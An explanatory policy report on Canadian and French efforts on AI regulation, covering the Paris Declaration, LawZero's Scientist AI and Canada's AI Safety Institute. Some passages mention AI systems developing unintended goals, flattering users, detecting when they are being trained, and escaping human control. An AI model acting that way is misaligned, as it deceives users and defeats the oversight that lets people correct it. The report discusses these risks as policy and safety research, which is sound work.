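Britain may matter most. It holds the G20 presidency in 2027 and plans to centre it on AI, aiming for shared principles and standards. G20 leaders created the FSB at an earlier summit in London. The British government could put Carney's board on the G20 agenda, but it has not said that it will. The G20 works by consensus, so the United States would still have to agree.

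## What have Carney and Macron done together on AI regulation?

Mark Carney and Emmanuel Macron have signed one joint text on AI regulation, the Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026, which came out of a meeting Macron convened. They had already been discussing AI for more than a year, mostly as a field for business and research, and the public record of those talks contains little about regulation.

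### From Carney's first Paris visit to the Evian summit

Canada and France were working together on AI before Carney took office. When Macron visited Canada in September 2024, he and Justin Trudeau, then prime minister, issued three declarations, including one on using AI responsibly, according to a government release carried by CNW (2024). When Carney visited Paris in early 2025, he and Macron wanted closer economic, defence and commercial ties in areas including "responsible and safe artificial intelligence", according to the Prime Minister of Canada's readout. On a call that December, they promised to advance cooperation on AI, critical minerals and energy, according to a later Prime Minister of Canada readout.

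When Carney appeared with Macron in Paris on 12 June 2026, he still spoke of AI mainly as business. CFJC Today's *Carney announces new intelligence exchange agreement with France* (2026) quotes him saying that companies in both countries were doing more together in energy, defence, critical minerals "and now in" AI. The intelligence agreement he announced that day was not about AI, but it could prove useful if the two governments want to exchange results from tests of dangerous models, because they would need a secure way to share secrets.

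France, which held the 2026 G7 presidency, hosted the leaders in Evian the following week. As the summit closed on 17 June, Macron called for better regulation of AI and warned of "non-cooperation between democracies", according to an AFP report published by Médias24, *G7 : Macron plaide pour une régulation de l'IA*. He may have been referring to the United States, whose export ban had shut down two Anthropic models that month.

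Canada's position at Evian is less clear. Before the summit, a release from the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) described AI as one of Canada and France's shared objectives and presented the meeting as an opportunity for Canada to act as a "reliable partner". Carney was worried about over-reliance on a few models, which is close to Macron's concern, but he does not appear to have backed any particular rule at the summit. The record supports only the claim that he favoured cooperation in general.

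### What did they discuss in September?

Carney was in France again on 16 September to hear Ursula von der Leyen speak, but there is no sign that he met Macron on that trip. The Canadian Press reported her saying that Europe wanted to team up with Canada, the United Kingdom and others on "model evaluation, verification, early warning, AI security and much more". All of these subjects appeared in some form in the Paris Declaration eight weeks later, so her speech was a better preview of it than anything Carney or Macron said that month. She also said that her planned talks with the leading AI companies would cover how Europe could support their efforts to "pace the frontier", a phrase Sam Altman had used when he agreed with Dario Amodei.

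The EU had just proposed making Canada its first associate member, and Carney had welcomed the idea, according to AP's *Macron and Carney to hold talks* (2026). That made it a good time for a European leader to call Canada a partner. President Trump's tariffs and talk of annexing Canada had pushed Ottawa towards Europe, and AI was a small part of that shift.

Carney and Macron met on 20 September in Saint-Pierre-et-Miquelon, a French archipelago off Newfoundland. Carney's office had told reporters beforehand that they would discuss aerospace, energy, critical minerals, quantum computing, satellites and supercomputing, but did not list AI regulation.

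Carney said that Canada, France, the United States and China were at the forefront of AI and needed to join forces to ensure adequate regulation, according to the AFP report in Estado de Minas, *França, Canadá, EUA e China devem "unir forças" por uma IA "segura"* (2026). He overstated Canada's standing by grouping it with the United States and China, but this is the clearest public statement on AI regulation that either leader made in the other's company before November. Carney has never specified the membership of his technology stability board, but if he thinks these four countries must regulate AI together, he presumably wants the United States and China in any body that coordinates the work.

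*Prime Minister Carney meets with President of France Emmanuel Macron* (2026), the readout from Carney's office, has one paragraph on AI, which refers back to the discussions at Evian. In it, the two leaders emphasise that leading AI nations "must collaborate", and Carney again calls Canada a reliable partner. The readout mentions neither regulation nor the technology stability board.

The Élysée, the French president's office, does not appear to have published a matching account. Macron's public remarks that day covered other subjects. La Télé's *Macron et Carney défendent un rapprochement profond* (2026) reports that he promised closer ties on fishing, security and energy, and thanked Carney for responding quickly to his request for energy projects. He was looking for new gas supplies because of the conflict in the Middle East.

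There is no public evidence that Carney and Macron discussed the board. It would be slightly surprising if they hadn't, because Carney had proposed it only days earlier and Macron was chairing the G7, the obvious place to start. Officials often leave a proposal out of a readout when the other side hasn't accepted it, so Carney may have mentioned the board and Macron may have been noncommittal, but this is a guess.

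Canada was among the signatories when the Call came out shortly afterwards, but France was not. Carney and Macron had agreed to continue their discussions in New York that week, but neither office seems to have reported what they said there about AI.

### What does the Paris Declaration commit its signers to?

Macron invited researchers, practitioners and industry figures to the Élysée for Monday 9 November, as *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (Intelligence Online, 2026) reported three days beforehand. About 50 people took part, some in Paris and others by video. They included Altman, Amodei, Microsoft president Brad Smith and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The French government published the resulting text as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), while the Dutch government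 called the same text the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). It is separate from the Call of September, which the signers cite as one of the efforts they are building on.

Governments, researchers and developers promise a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. They want it to focus on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on loss of control over increasingly autonomous models. An existing international network for measuring and evaluating advanced AI would help make results comparable. The signers also agree to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository for them. This is probably the easiest promise to check, because people can see whether the repository exists.

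On accountability, the signers commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, backed by independent evaluation. This commitment has little effect in a country whose authorities have set no such standards. Governments also recognise that the law needs to make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders, but they do not promise to pass such a law.

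The developers also promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build ways of shutting down models under their control, even during training and internal use. They make a much weaker promise on outside testing, which they will support "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices. A company that allows few outside testers today could therefore continue to do so.

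The Call had asked for mandatory testing before release. Of the first six governments to sign in Paris, all but France had also signed the Call, so five of them accepted a softer demand than the one they had made seven weeks earlier. In return, they got signatures from some of the companies concerned, whereas no company had signed the September text. That seems a reasonable trade, provided the companies take the word "appropriate" seriously.

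In the text, the companies commit to having the means to shut down their systems, but no one else gets the power to decide when they must do so. Some reporting overstated this promise. Nichols (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, wrote that the companies had committed to shutting down their systems when things go awry.

Developers also acknowledge the risk that people will remove a model's safeguards, but want to preserve the benefits of open-weight development, in which companies let anyone download a model. This balance matters to signers such as Mistral AI and Hugging Face, whose businesses depend partly on open models.

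In the last group of commitments, the signers support rapid alert systems and see value in classifying incidents the same way. They want companies and governments to share timely information about serious cyber incidents, failures of control over AI and early signs of serious harm. The Call had left open who should receive such reports. The Paris text covers exchanges among governments, among companies and between the two, but still names no office to collect the reports. Governments also commit to offering whistleblowers confidential channels.

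Carney's board does not appear in the document. The nearest thing to a new institution is an agreement to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". This is more tentative than the Call's wording on a new body, and far from the institution Carney had been promoting for two months.

The declaration's signers write of the urgency of "tangible and immediate results", but they set no deadlines, including for the common framework, the repository or the alert systems, and schedule no meeting to review progress. They also set no penalty for breaking a promise. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that the declaration lacks teeth, and Stanciuc pointed out that it contains no shared risk limits. The criticism is fair, because without an agreed limit a developer could disclose that a model is dangerous, release it the same day and still claim to have kept its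 word.

Other governments may end up handling any follow-up. La Télé notes that Macron leaves office in May 2027, six months after the meeting. Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 that year, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026).

### Who signed, and what part did Canada play?

The list of signers changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) contains the first version and a note that the statement was open to new endorsements. The Dutch government's list of 10 November includes three more governments.

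| | Canadian list, 9 November | Dutch list, 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | The same six, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Synthesia, Domyn, Sakana AI | The same, without Sakana AI |
| Civil society | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | None listed |

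The Dutch list covers only political leaders and chief executives, so the four civil society groups missing from it have probably not withdrawn. The missing company is harder to explain and may have been left out by mistake.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Macron said that participants had agreed on independent public assessments, faster alerts and accountability for developers, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*. But Bessent took part and his government did not sign, so the agreement was narrower than Macron made it sound. Elon Musk's xAI is missing from both lists, although Musk had endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace in September. Germany and the European Commission are also missing from both, although they had backed the Call.

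The Canadian government, the company Cohere and the civil society group LawZero all signed. France was the only other country with a government, a company and a civil society group on the first list. Carney may have played little part in the meeting. His office issued its statement from Ottawa, which suggests that he joined by video if he joined at all.

The published versions also contain a small clue about who wrote the text. In the French and Dutch versions, the signers call for urgent results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification", but the Canadian version omits verification. Ottawa appears to have put its copy online earlier in the day than the Élysée did, so it probably used a slightly older draft that the French then changed. A government leading the drafting would normally have had the final wording. A copying mistake could also explain the difference,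 and Canadian officials may well have commented on drafts, but France is the more likely author.

### How do the French and Canadian approaches differ?

Not all French ministers talk about AI risk as Macron did in November. On 16 September, the day of von der Leyen's speech, Finance Minister Roland Lescure objected that calls to slow AI were now coming from "those at the top of the class". He thought these calls served US companies. The worry is that if everyone slows down together, the leading companies will stay ahead and a French developer such as Mistral AI will lose its chance to catch up.

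Whether he is right depends on who would have to slow down. A limit on only the most capable models would hold back OpenAI and Anthropic while smaller rivals kept working, which would help Mistral AI. His objection is stronger against Amodei's request that the US government loosen antitrust rules so that AI companies could cooperate on safety, which Aidan Gomez of Cohere called a red flag. French and Canadian developers therefore have a similar reason to distrust a slowdown led by their American competitors. The Paris text includes no call for a slowdown, which presumably made it easier for both Mistral AI and Cohere to sign.

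Macron treats AI partly as a matter of national security. Loupia (2026) reported in *Emmanuel Macron place l'IA au rang du nucléaire et de l'espace* that Macron devoted an entire defence council to it on 14 October. France's legislation is behind its diplomacy, at least on cybersecurity. Loupia also noted that security obligations for French companies were waiting on a cybersecurity bill that the National Assembly had yet to debate in full session, nearly two years after the EU's deadline.

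Macron also wants Europe to compete in AI. On 2 December, the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) announced a public-private initiative for European research in "sovereign" AI. The following day, Euronews' *Eight European groups agree in Paris to collaborate* (2026) reported an agreement meant to help "win the AI race". A government can want both safer models and European ones, but one that is trying to catch up has a reason to keep common rules light. This may be why Macron has preferred voluntary promises to the mandatory testing in the Call.

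Carney has the same mixture of motives as Macron, but they differ more in method. Macron brings companies and willing governments together to sign a text, while Carney wants a permanent body of states. Macron's approach is quicker and includes developers whose own government is hostile to international rules. Carney's might achieve more, but only if the United States and probably China agreed to join. Carney evidently did not think Paris had solved the problem, since nine days later he was still warning about the lack of global AI governance, Euronews reported.

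France has played the larger role in Carney and Macron's joint work on AI regulation. It hosted the Evian summit, the September talks and the Paris meeting, and it probably drafted the declaration. Canada's distinctive contribution is the proposal for a technology stability board, which Macron does not appear to have endorsed publicly.

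## What does Canada contribute through money, testing and law?

When asked about leadership, Solomon cited the funding for Bengio's research, and that funding is large for this field. But Canada has much less capacity than Britain to test models, and no Canadian law appears to require a developer to test a frontier model before releasing it.

### How much will LawZero receive?

On 16 September, Canada and Germany announced up to C$300 million for LawZero. Riehl (2026) reported in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that the non-profit had "secured" the full sum, but LawZero (2026) described it as a commitment of "up to" that amount. The final figure could therefore be lower, and neither government seems to have said what would determine it.

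The announcement gave a combined figure of C$300 million for both countries. Solomon cited C$150 million in Ottawa, exactly half, so the two governments are probably paying equal shares. Jäger wrote in November that Canada and Germany had together invested $150 million, which doesn't match the announcement. He may have mistaken Canada's share for the total.

There does not appear to be a public timetable or list of conditions either. Without a timetable, the size of the contribution is hard to judge, because C$150 million would be C$50 million a year over three years but only C$15 million a year over ten.

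LawZero has been clearer about how it will use the money. It plans to hire more researchers, open an office in Berlin and obtain much more computing power, partly through two Canadian data centre companies, Hypertec and 5C. *ALL IN 2026* (Fortin, 2026) reported that only part of the computing infrastructure will be in Canada. By 1 December, LawZero had chosen the head of a McGill University policy centre to lead the Berlin expansion, The Logic reported.

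The grant followed months of preparation. On 14 February, Solomon and his German counterpart, Karsten Wildberger, signed a declaration on AI cooperation and launched an alliance on "sovereign" technology, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). Five days later, The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand* reported that the federal government would support the non-profit, which could not yet say how much money it wanted.

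Before the governments stepped in, LawZero depended on donors. *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025) reported that it had raised a little over US$35 million by August 2025, including a grant from the Gates Foundation. The full C$300 million would be roughly six times that total. LawZero had about 40 staff in July, and its co-president, Sam Ramadori, expected 100 within a year and eventually well over 300. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reported that Ramadori was already seeking federal money for growth and computing.

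LawZero has said it chose to be a non-profit partly to protect its work from market and government pressure. Two governments are now likely to be its largest funders, and Solomon has described the investment as a way to build AI "on Canadian terms". He may never interfere in the research, but if LawZero concluded that a Canadian company's model was dangerous, it would have to criticise an industry that its main funder wants to promote. Funding from a second government should help, since LawZero would not depend entirely on Ottawa.

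### How is Scientist AI meant to work?

LawZero's main project, Scientist AI, is an attempt to build a very capable system with no goals of its own. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* begins with how companies train today's assistants to please users. This training makes the models sensitive to the effects of their own answers, which can lead to flattery and, more seriously, to goals that nobody intended.

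*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) breaks agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances", the actions open to a system. It proposes increasing intelligence while limiting the other two. A system built this way could understand how a cyberattack works without having the goal of launching one or the means to do so.

The central component is the Predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement is true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) sets out how LawZero would train it. Suppose that the training data include a bank chief executive's claim that the bank is sound:

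1. The researchers attach the context to the claim. The Predictor learns from "the chief executive said in March that the bank is sound", so it does not treat the claim itself as a fact.
2. They add a separate statement in plain factual form, "the bank is sound". The data do not say whether this is true, so the Predictor has to estimate it.
3. Training favours the estimates that best explain all the evidence. If the bank collapsed in April, the best explanation may be that the chief executive was wrong or lying.
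4. As training continues, the estimates should approach the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach from the same evidence.

An ordinary language model learns to predict what people write, so it can learn their errors and evasions along with their knowledge. The Predictor is supposed to treat what people write as evidence about the world. If the training works, it would have no reason to slant an answer, because it would not be trying to achieve any outcome.

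LawZero's immediate aim is to attach such a system to other companies' models as a guardrail. If an AI agent proposed running a program on a hospital's network, for example, Scientist AI would estimate the chance of serious harm, and the agent could go ahead only if the estimate was below a set limit. People would still have to define serious harm and choose the limit. A strict limit would block a lot of useful work, and companies might then loosen it or switch the guardrail off.

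The safety case is also narrower than the slogan "safe by design" suggests. In its summary of the paper, LawZero says that the argument rests on assumptions and addresses only the risk that the Predictor itself develops hidden goals. It does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or more capable agents built on top of the Predictor. The last exclusion matters because LawZero is now researching such agents. Customers will probably want systems that act, and those systems bring back some of the agency that the design removes.

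So far, LawZero's evidence for Scientist AI is mostly theoretical. It has published a formal argument and proposed experiments to test the assumptions behind it. It also lists research on conventional models, including a paper on whether a model could detect from noise in its computations that it was being trained. But LawZero does not appear to have shown a working guardrail that reliably stops a frontier model from causing harm. In July, its staff still saw several possible routes to a product, from an add-on for existing models to a complete alternative to ChatGPT.

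It is reasonable for governments to fund this research. The leading companies are mostly building agents, so they have less reason to spend heavily on a system designed not to be one. The research may fail, but a success could be useful in every country. Solomon's claim that Canada is "very leading" is fair if he means the amount of public money going into an unusual line of safety research, but premature if he means that Canada has found a way to control frontier AI.

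### Bengio's advice and the national AI strategy

Bengio also has influence outside LawZero. He spoke at a UN Security Council debate on AI a year before the Council invited him to speak on 23 September. Canada was not a member of the Council on either occasion. Outside experts who brief the Council speak for themselves, so the invitation is evidence of Bengio's standing but little evidence of Canada's. He also chaired the International AI Safety Report, a review, supported by many governments, of the evidence on AI risks.

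On 2 October, Prime Minister Carney appointed Bengio to a new 13-member National Council on Artificial Intelligence. Hemmadi (2026) reports in *Carney picks big-name researchers and investors for new AI advisory council* that the group will advise on the national AI strategy and on safety. Carney's office listed its subjects as competitiveness, AI adoption, digital infrastructure, research and the public service. Its other members include the investor Jordan Jacobs and Patrick Pichette, a former technology executive who now runs a federal agency. Bengio can raise frontier risks there, but he will compete for attention with people whose main interest is growth.

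The government's strategy, launched in June as *AI for All*, has a similar balance. It aims to raise the share of businesses that use AI from 12 to 60 per cent by 2034. In *Q&A*, a July interview, Soltys (2026) asked Solomon why the government should promote a particular technology. Solomon compared AI to broadband and said that everyone should have access to the opportunities, while the government should also try to reduce the risks. Torys' *AI for all* (2026), a law firm's guide to the strategy, lists a C$500 million fund for Canadian technology companies. The strategy has a tenth as much, C$50 million, for the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

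### Can the Canadian AI Safety Institute test frontier models?

The government set up the institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. It is part of the federal innovation department but relies on the National Research Council for some projects and on CIFAR, a research organisation that funds academics across the country, for others. This arrangement gives it access to good researchers without needing a large staff. The arrangement is less suited to testing a new model at two weeks' notice, which requires a permanent team with secure computers and the right to see the model early.

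Solomon told Jäger in November that the government had invested "another $50 million", so the strategy money seems to add to the original budget and bring the total to C$100 million. If the new money also covers five years, the institute will have about C$20 million a year while the two grants overlap.

The British equivalent, the AI Security Institute, says its budget is £66 million a year, or about C$120 million, which is more than the Canadian institute has received in both grants combined. The American case suggests that influence does not depend on public money alone. Congress set aside no more than US$10 million for the American institute in 2024, but American officials have jurisdiction over the leading developers, which Canadian officials lack.

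If Canada's share is C$150 million, the government is putting more into LawZero, a single non-profit, than into its own testing body. LawZero's work could eventually make models safer, but Ottawa can't use it to find out whether a model coming out next month is dangerous.

Solomon told Jäger that the institute looks at "model testing, model evaluations, model release, and incident reporting". "Looks at" could mean running tests or studying how others run them. The institute has done some practical work. In 2025, Canada took part in a joint exercise led by Singapore, in which testers from several countries compared methods for evaluating AI agents. Such exercises help make results comparable, but they do not check a particular model before its release.

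No public agreement appears to give the Canadian institute access to unreleased models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The British institute has had such access for some time. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published the findings. The Canadian institute has no widely known published evaluation of this kind. It may have done confidential work, especially on cybersecurity, but other governments and the public can't judge tests they haven't seen.

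### What does the partnership with Britain add?

Canada's best way to improve testing is probably to work with the UK. The two countries first agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety in May 2024. The following year, Canada's AI safety institute pledged C$1 million to a British research project on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* describes a programme that offers researchers grants, computing power and venture capital, and has Bengio on its advisory board.

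Under the agreement that Solomon renewed in London on 13 October, the governments will work on compatible security standards and share more information, using Five Eyes intelligence channels for sensitive reports. Their experts will also hold regular exchanges on what frontier models can do, new risks and evaluation methods.

The last area is the most relevant to Solomon's claim, but its wording is the weakest. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada says only that the two sides are "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The statement gives no budget, number of staff or date for a first joint test. It also does not say that British testers will share their access to unreleased models, which their agreements with the companies may not allow.

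The official statement describes the partnership as combining Canadian research with British expertise in testing. That is accurate, and more modest than Solomon's remark about leading. Canada would benefit a great deal if its staff worked alongside the British testers, even without access to the most sensitive models, because they would learn how to run such tests at home. Britain would get more researchers and a partner with close ties to Bengio.

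The Five Eyes channels may prove useful because the group, made up of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, connects Canada with the government best placed to learn about a dangerous American model. In June, Canada and Britain used the partnership to urge organisations to respond to AI's growing cyber risks. But most of the countries that signed the Call are outside the group. If Canada learns of a serious incident through these channels, it may not be free to tell Norway or Kenya.

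### Does Canadian law require tests?

Canada regulates many uses of AI. Solomon gave the example of an AI-run medical device, which a company can't release without approval. Privacy, consumer protection and criminal law also apply to people and companies that use AI. But these laws deal with particular products and kinds of conduct. None appears to require a developer to check, before releasing a general-purpose model, whether it can help make a weapon or escape human control.

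Solomon came close to acknowledging this in Vancouver. After defending the existing rules, he told Jäger that what happens at the frontier was "a real concern", then turned to bills that deal with other harms. He said he had tabled legislation that would give people a right to have their data deleted, help them get deepfakes taken down and stop surveillance pricing, in which sellers use personal data to set each customer's price.

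The chatbot rules he had cited in September were still a proposal at that time. A Canadian bill has to pass three readings in the House of Commons and three in the Senate, then receive royal assent. Even then, the government often has to write regulations before the main duties apply. On 10 November, Solomon was still describing what his legislation "will" give people and saying that the digital regulator was being set up. The regulator is supposed to "have teeth", but it will have nothing to enforce until Parliament passes legislation.

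Rules for chatbots usually concern how a finished product treats its users. For example, California's law on companion chatbots requires operators to tell users in some circumstances that they are talking to a machine, and to have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide. If the Canadian rules are similar, they could protect children and vulnerable adults, which is a good reason to pass them. But they would do little about a model that breaks into a power company's network, and nothing about a dangerous model that a company uses only internally.

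Canada tried to pass a broader law before. In June 2022, François-Philippe Champagne, then the industry minister, introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten privacy law. The act would have made companies assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, but it left the definition of those systems to later regulations. Critics objected to the vagueness, the lack of consultation and the plan to put enforcement inside a department that also promotes the industry.

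ChatGPT came out five months after the bill was introduced, and Champagne later proposed amendments to cover general-purpose AI. These would have required developers to assess and reduce risks before making such a system available. A parliamentary committee was still studying the bill when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau prorogued Parliament on 6 January 2025, which killed it. The right to deletion in Solomon's new legislation resembles part of the old bill's privacy section, but he does not seem to have revived the duties for general-purpose models.

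In the meantime, the government has relied on a voluntary code for advanced generative AI, published in September 2023. Cohere and other companies that signed it promised to assess risks and test their systems for weaknesses. Companies that break the promise face no legal penalty, and the code does not cover companies that have not signed.

The European Union's AI Act shows that a legal requirement is possible. Since August 2025, it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The rules cover American companies that offer such models in Europe. Canada's market is much smaller, so a company might respond to a strict Canadian law by launching its model there later or not at all. Ottawa could reduce that risk by accepting test results that already satisfy the EU or the British institute.

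### How do these measures compare with the Call?

Canada can meet the Call's requests to governments itself, but it can only get companies to meet the requests addressed to them through law or persuasion. The table compares each request with what Canada had in place or had proposed by early December.

| Request in the Call | Canada's contribution | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory testing before release | Research on testing at the Canadian AI Safety Institute | A law, or an agreement with the main developers |
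| Independent evaluation with enough access | C$100 million for the institute and possible joint work with Britain | A known right to examine unreleased models |
| Transparent safety protocols | A voluntary code and the company promises in the Paris Declaration | Penalties for companies that do not comply |
| Common standards between governments | Work with Britain on compatible security standards | An agreed standard for frontier models |
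| Sharing reports of serious incidents | Exchanges with Britain and through the Five Eyes | A duty on companies to report, and a channel to the other signers |
| Expertise for countries in every region | LawZero's published research | Money or testing help for countries that lack them |
| Exploring a new international body | Carney's technology stability board | A published plan and other governments' commitment |

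Canada has contributed something in every area, which is probably true of few other signers. Its contributions are strongest in funding researchers and talking to allies, and weakest where it would have to impose duties on companies. Although the signers promised no laws, a government that has asked companies for mandatory testing is in an awkward position if it does not mandate any.

The measures Solomon cited mainly benefit Canada, Germany and Britain, and do little for signers such as Kenya and South Africa. LawZero's papers are open to anyone, but a ministry in Nairobi would need trained people and computing power to use them. Places for foreign testers at the Canadian institute would cost little compared with the LawZero grant and would give Canada a more convincing answer to the request about expertise.

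Ottawa could also close the gap in incident reporting at fairly low cost. It could require companies that offer frontier models in Canada to tell the institute about serious failures, including those abroad, within a few days. American developers already have to report some of these failures to the EU, so they would mostly be sending a second copy. The institute would then have information to share with the other signers without needing early access to any model.

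## Why might Canada promote a global body without claiming to lead it?

No Canadian official appears to have explained why Solomon did not say that Canada leads on AI oversight. Any explanation is therefore an inference, and four are plausible: caution towards the Trump administration, a wish to attract other countries, a division of work between Carney and Solomon, and the government's economic priorities. More than one could be true.

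The most useful evidence comes from a meeting between G7 leaders and AI executives in Evian on 17 June, three months before the Ottawa exchange. Sam Altman proposed a forum where countries could set AI standards, and Carney compared it to the Financial Stability Board, as Hemmadi (2026) reported in *G7 leaders and tech CEOs look for common front on AI standards*. Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, reportedly wanted the United States to lead any such effort, and Carney reportedly said that Washington could take the lead.

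Much of this account comes from Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, who had an interest in crediting the idea to Altman. But if the account is right, Carney had offered the leading role to someone else long before reporters asked Solomon about it.

### Is Canada trying not to provoke Trump?

Trump attacked AI regulation shortly before each of Solomon's September answers. Global News' *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a "hoax"* (2026) reported that on 14 September, two days before the Montreal panel, he called efforts to limit AI part of a "SICK conspiracy". On 22 September, the day before the Ottawa exchange, he told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, reported that Trump spoke less than an hour after António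 Guterres asked for "responsible pacing" of the technology.

Trump told the Assembly that whoever masters AI first wins and that he would not "stifle growth" (Kovac, 2026, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*). He could easily see a government that led a campaign for global oversight as trying to slow America down.

Canada has more to lose from angering Donald Trump than most countries do. About three-quarters of its goods exports went to the United States in 2024, and since 2025 Canada has been trying to negotiate relief from his tariffs.

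Canada has also given way to Trump on technology policy before. In June 2024, Parliament passed a 3 per cent digital services tax on the revenue above C$20 million a year that large technology companies earned from Canadian users. The tax fell mostly on American companies such as Google, Amazon and Meta. The first bills, due by 30 June 2025, would have been large because the tax reached back to 2022. On 27 June, Trump broke off trade talks over the tax. Two days later, Carney's government announced that it would withdraw the tax, and the talks resumed.

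Ministers could have learned from this that Trump will punish Canada for rules that hurt American technology companies. They could also have drawn the opposite lesson, that concessions achieve little, since he raised some tariffs on Canadian goods to 35 per cent that August and broke off talks again in October over a television advertisement. The board is also a much smaller provocation than the tax, because it would take no money from American companies and Trump has little to retaliate against until it exists.

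Paul Samson, president of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian policy institute, offered this explanation in December 2025. He said Canada was "a little bit shy to stick its head out there too much" because of Trump and the American technology companies, according to The Canadian Press' *Carney has sketched the broad strokes of an AI policy* (2025). Samson talks to officials from many governments, so his view deserves some weight, but he was describing Canada nine months before the Call.

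Solomon was playing down American opposition at the time. He and Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the European Commission, both insisted to the agency that the opposition was nuanced because American states were still regulating AI. Days later, Trump signed an executive order to block the states from doing so.

Caution towards Trump cannot be the whole explanation. Carney signed the Call when Britain, France and Japan did not, and in November he complained about the lack of global AI governance at a summit that Trump also attended. Two days after Trump's post about a conspiracy, Solomon called the growing appetite for regulation a "good thing" in Montreal, The Canadian Press reported. A government trying mainly to avoid Trump's attention would have said less. Caution better explains Canada's tone, because Ottawa can back oversight without claiming to lead a movement that Trump has denounced.

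A more practical argument is that the board needs the United States. Trump rejects international control of AI, but his administration has used export controls against a leading developer. If Washington accepted any international body, it would probably be one that Americans ran. Carney's reported offer in June fits this reasoning, and it would be hard to repeat if his minister were telling reporters that Canada was in charge.

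### Dependence on American models

US export controls in June also showed how much Canada depends on decisions made in Washington. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States". The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to a company statement quoted in Chattopadhyay's *The Lesson for Canada in the Anthropic Ban* (2026). To comply, Anthropic had to switch the models off for every customer, including Americans. AP's *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026) reported that the government cited a national security concern without specifying it.

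Canadian customers were cut off until the models returned on 1 July, and Ottawa had no legal means of reversing the order. Two days after the order, Carney told reporters in Ireland, "Nobody's done anything wrong in this situation," but said Canada and others would be at fault if they did not "build out and diversify", according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). In a speech in Dublin, he said that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI", AP reported.

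His restraint fits the theory that he avoids confronting Trump. It may also have been tactical, since he was about to meet Trump at the G7 and wanted the models back.

Canada already had a plan to reduce its dependence. In the *AI for All* strategy, launched on 4 June, the government described AI as "a game of scale that is dominated by hegemons and hyperscalers". Hyperscalers are the companies that run the largest data centres. The government proposed a coalition of democracies that would pool research, talent, computing power and procurement, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns foreign AI platforms can be used against Canadians*. Pooled procurement matters because a Canadian or German company would find it easier to finance a large model if several governments had promised to buy access to it.

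The government was much less modest about this plan than about the board. It wrote of Canada helping to lead other middle powers, and *Canada bids to lead middle powers in AI sovereignty race* (Djuric, 2026) described the strategy as a bid for leadership. So Canada is willing to claim leadership on AI when the aim is to build alternatives to American products, which counts against general Canadian modesty as an explanation.

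The two projects need different partners. Middle powers can build and buy their own models without the United States, and the plan is meant to reduce their reliance on it. The board, however, needs American membership. Canada can therefore offer to lead the middle powers, but leading the board would mean asking the United States, the strongest member, to follow.

### Would a shared project attract more countries?

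Solomon's remark in Montreal that no single country was trying to take credit is the best evidence for the coalition-building explanation. Governments would presumably be more willing to join and fund a board they had helped to shape. China would probably be wary of a Canadian project because Canada is so close to the United States, and Trump would be unlikely to join a project that another leader could present as a victory. The FSB is a good precedent for shared ownership, since it has had Italian, American and Dutch chairs as well as Carney.

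Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Ontario, wants countries to form flexible coalitions "layer by layer" rather than one fixed alliance that tries to solve everything, according to Ivey Business School's *Governing AI as a question of public power* (2026). Canada might work with Germany on research, Britain on testing and the G7 on standards. No country would need to lead all of these groups, and a minister who claimed to lead one might annoy partners in another. But Daley was explaining how Canada could gain more options in a crisis, not interpreting Solomon's remarks.

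Other initiatives that autumn are evidence against this explanation. Norway and Finland publicly sponsored the Call, and Macron named the Paris Declaration after his own capital. Both texts drew signatures quickly, so visible sponsors do not seem to have deterred many people. A permanent institution may be different because its founders have to agree on who will run it, but Canada had not reached that stage by December.

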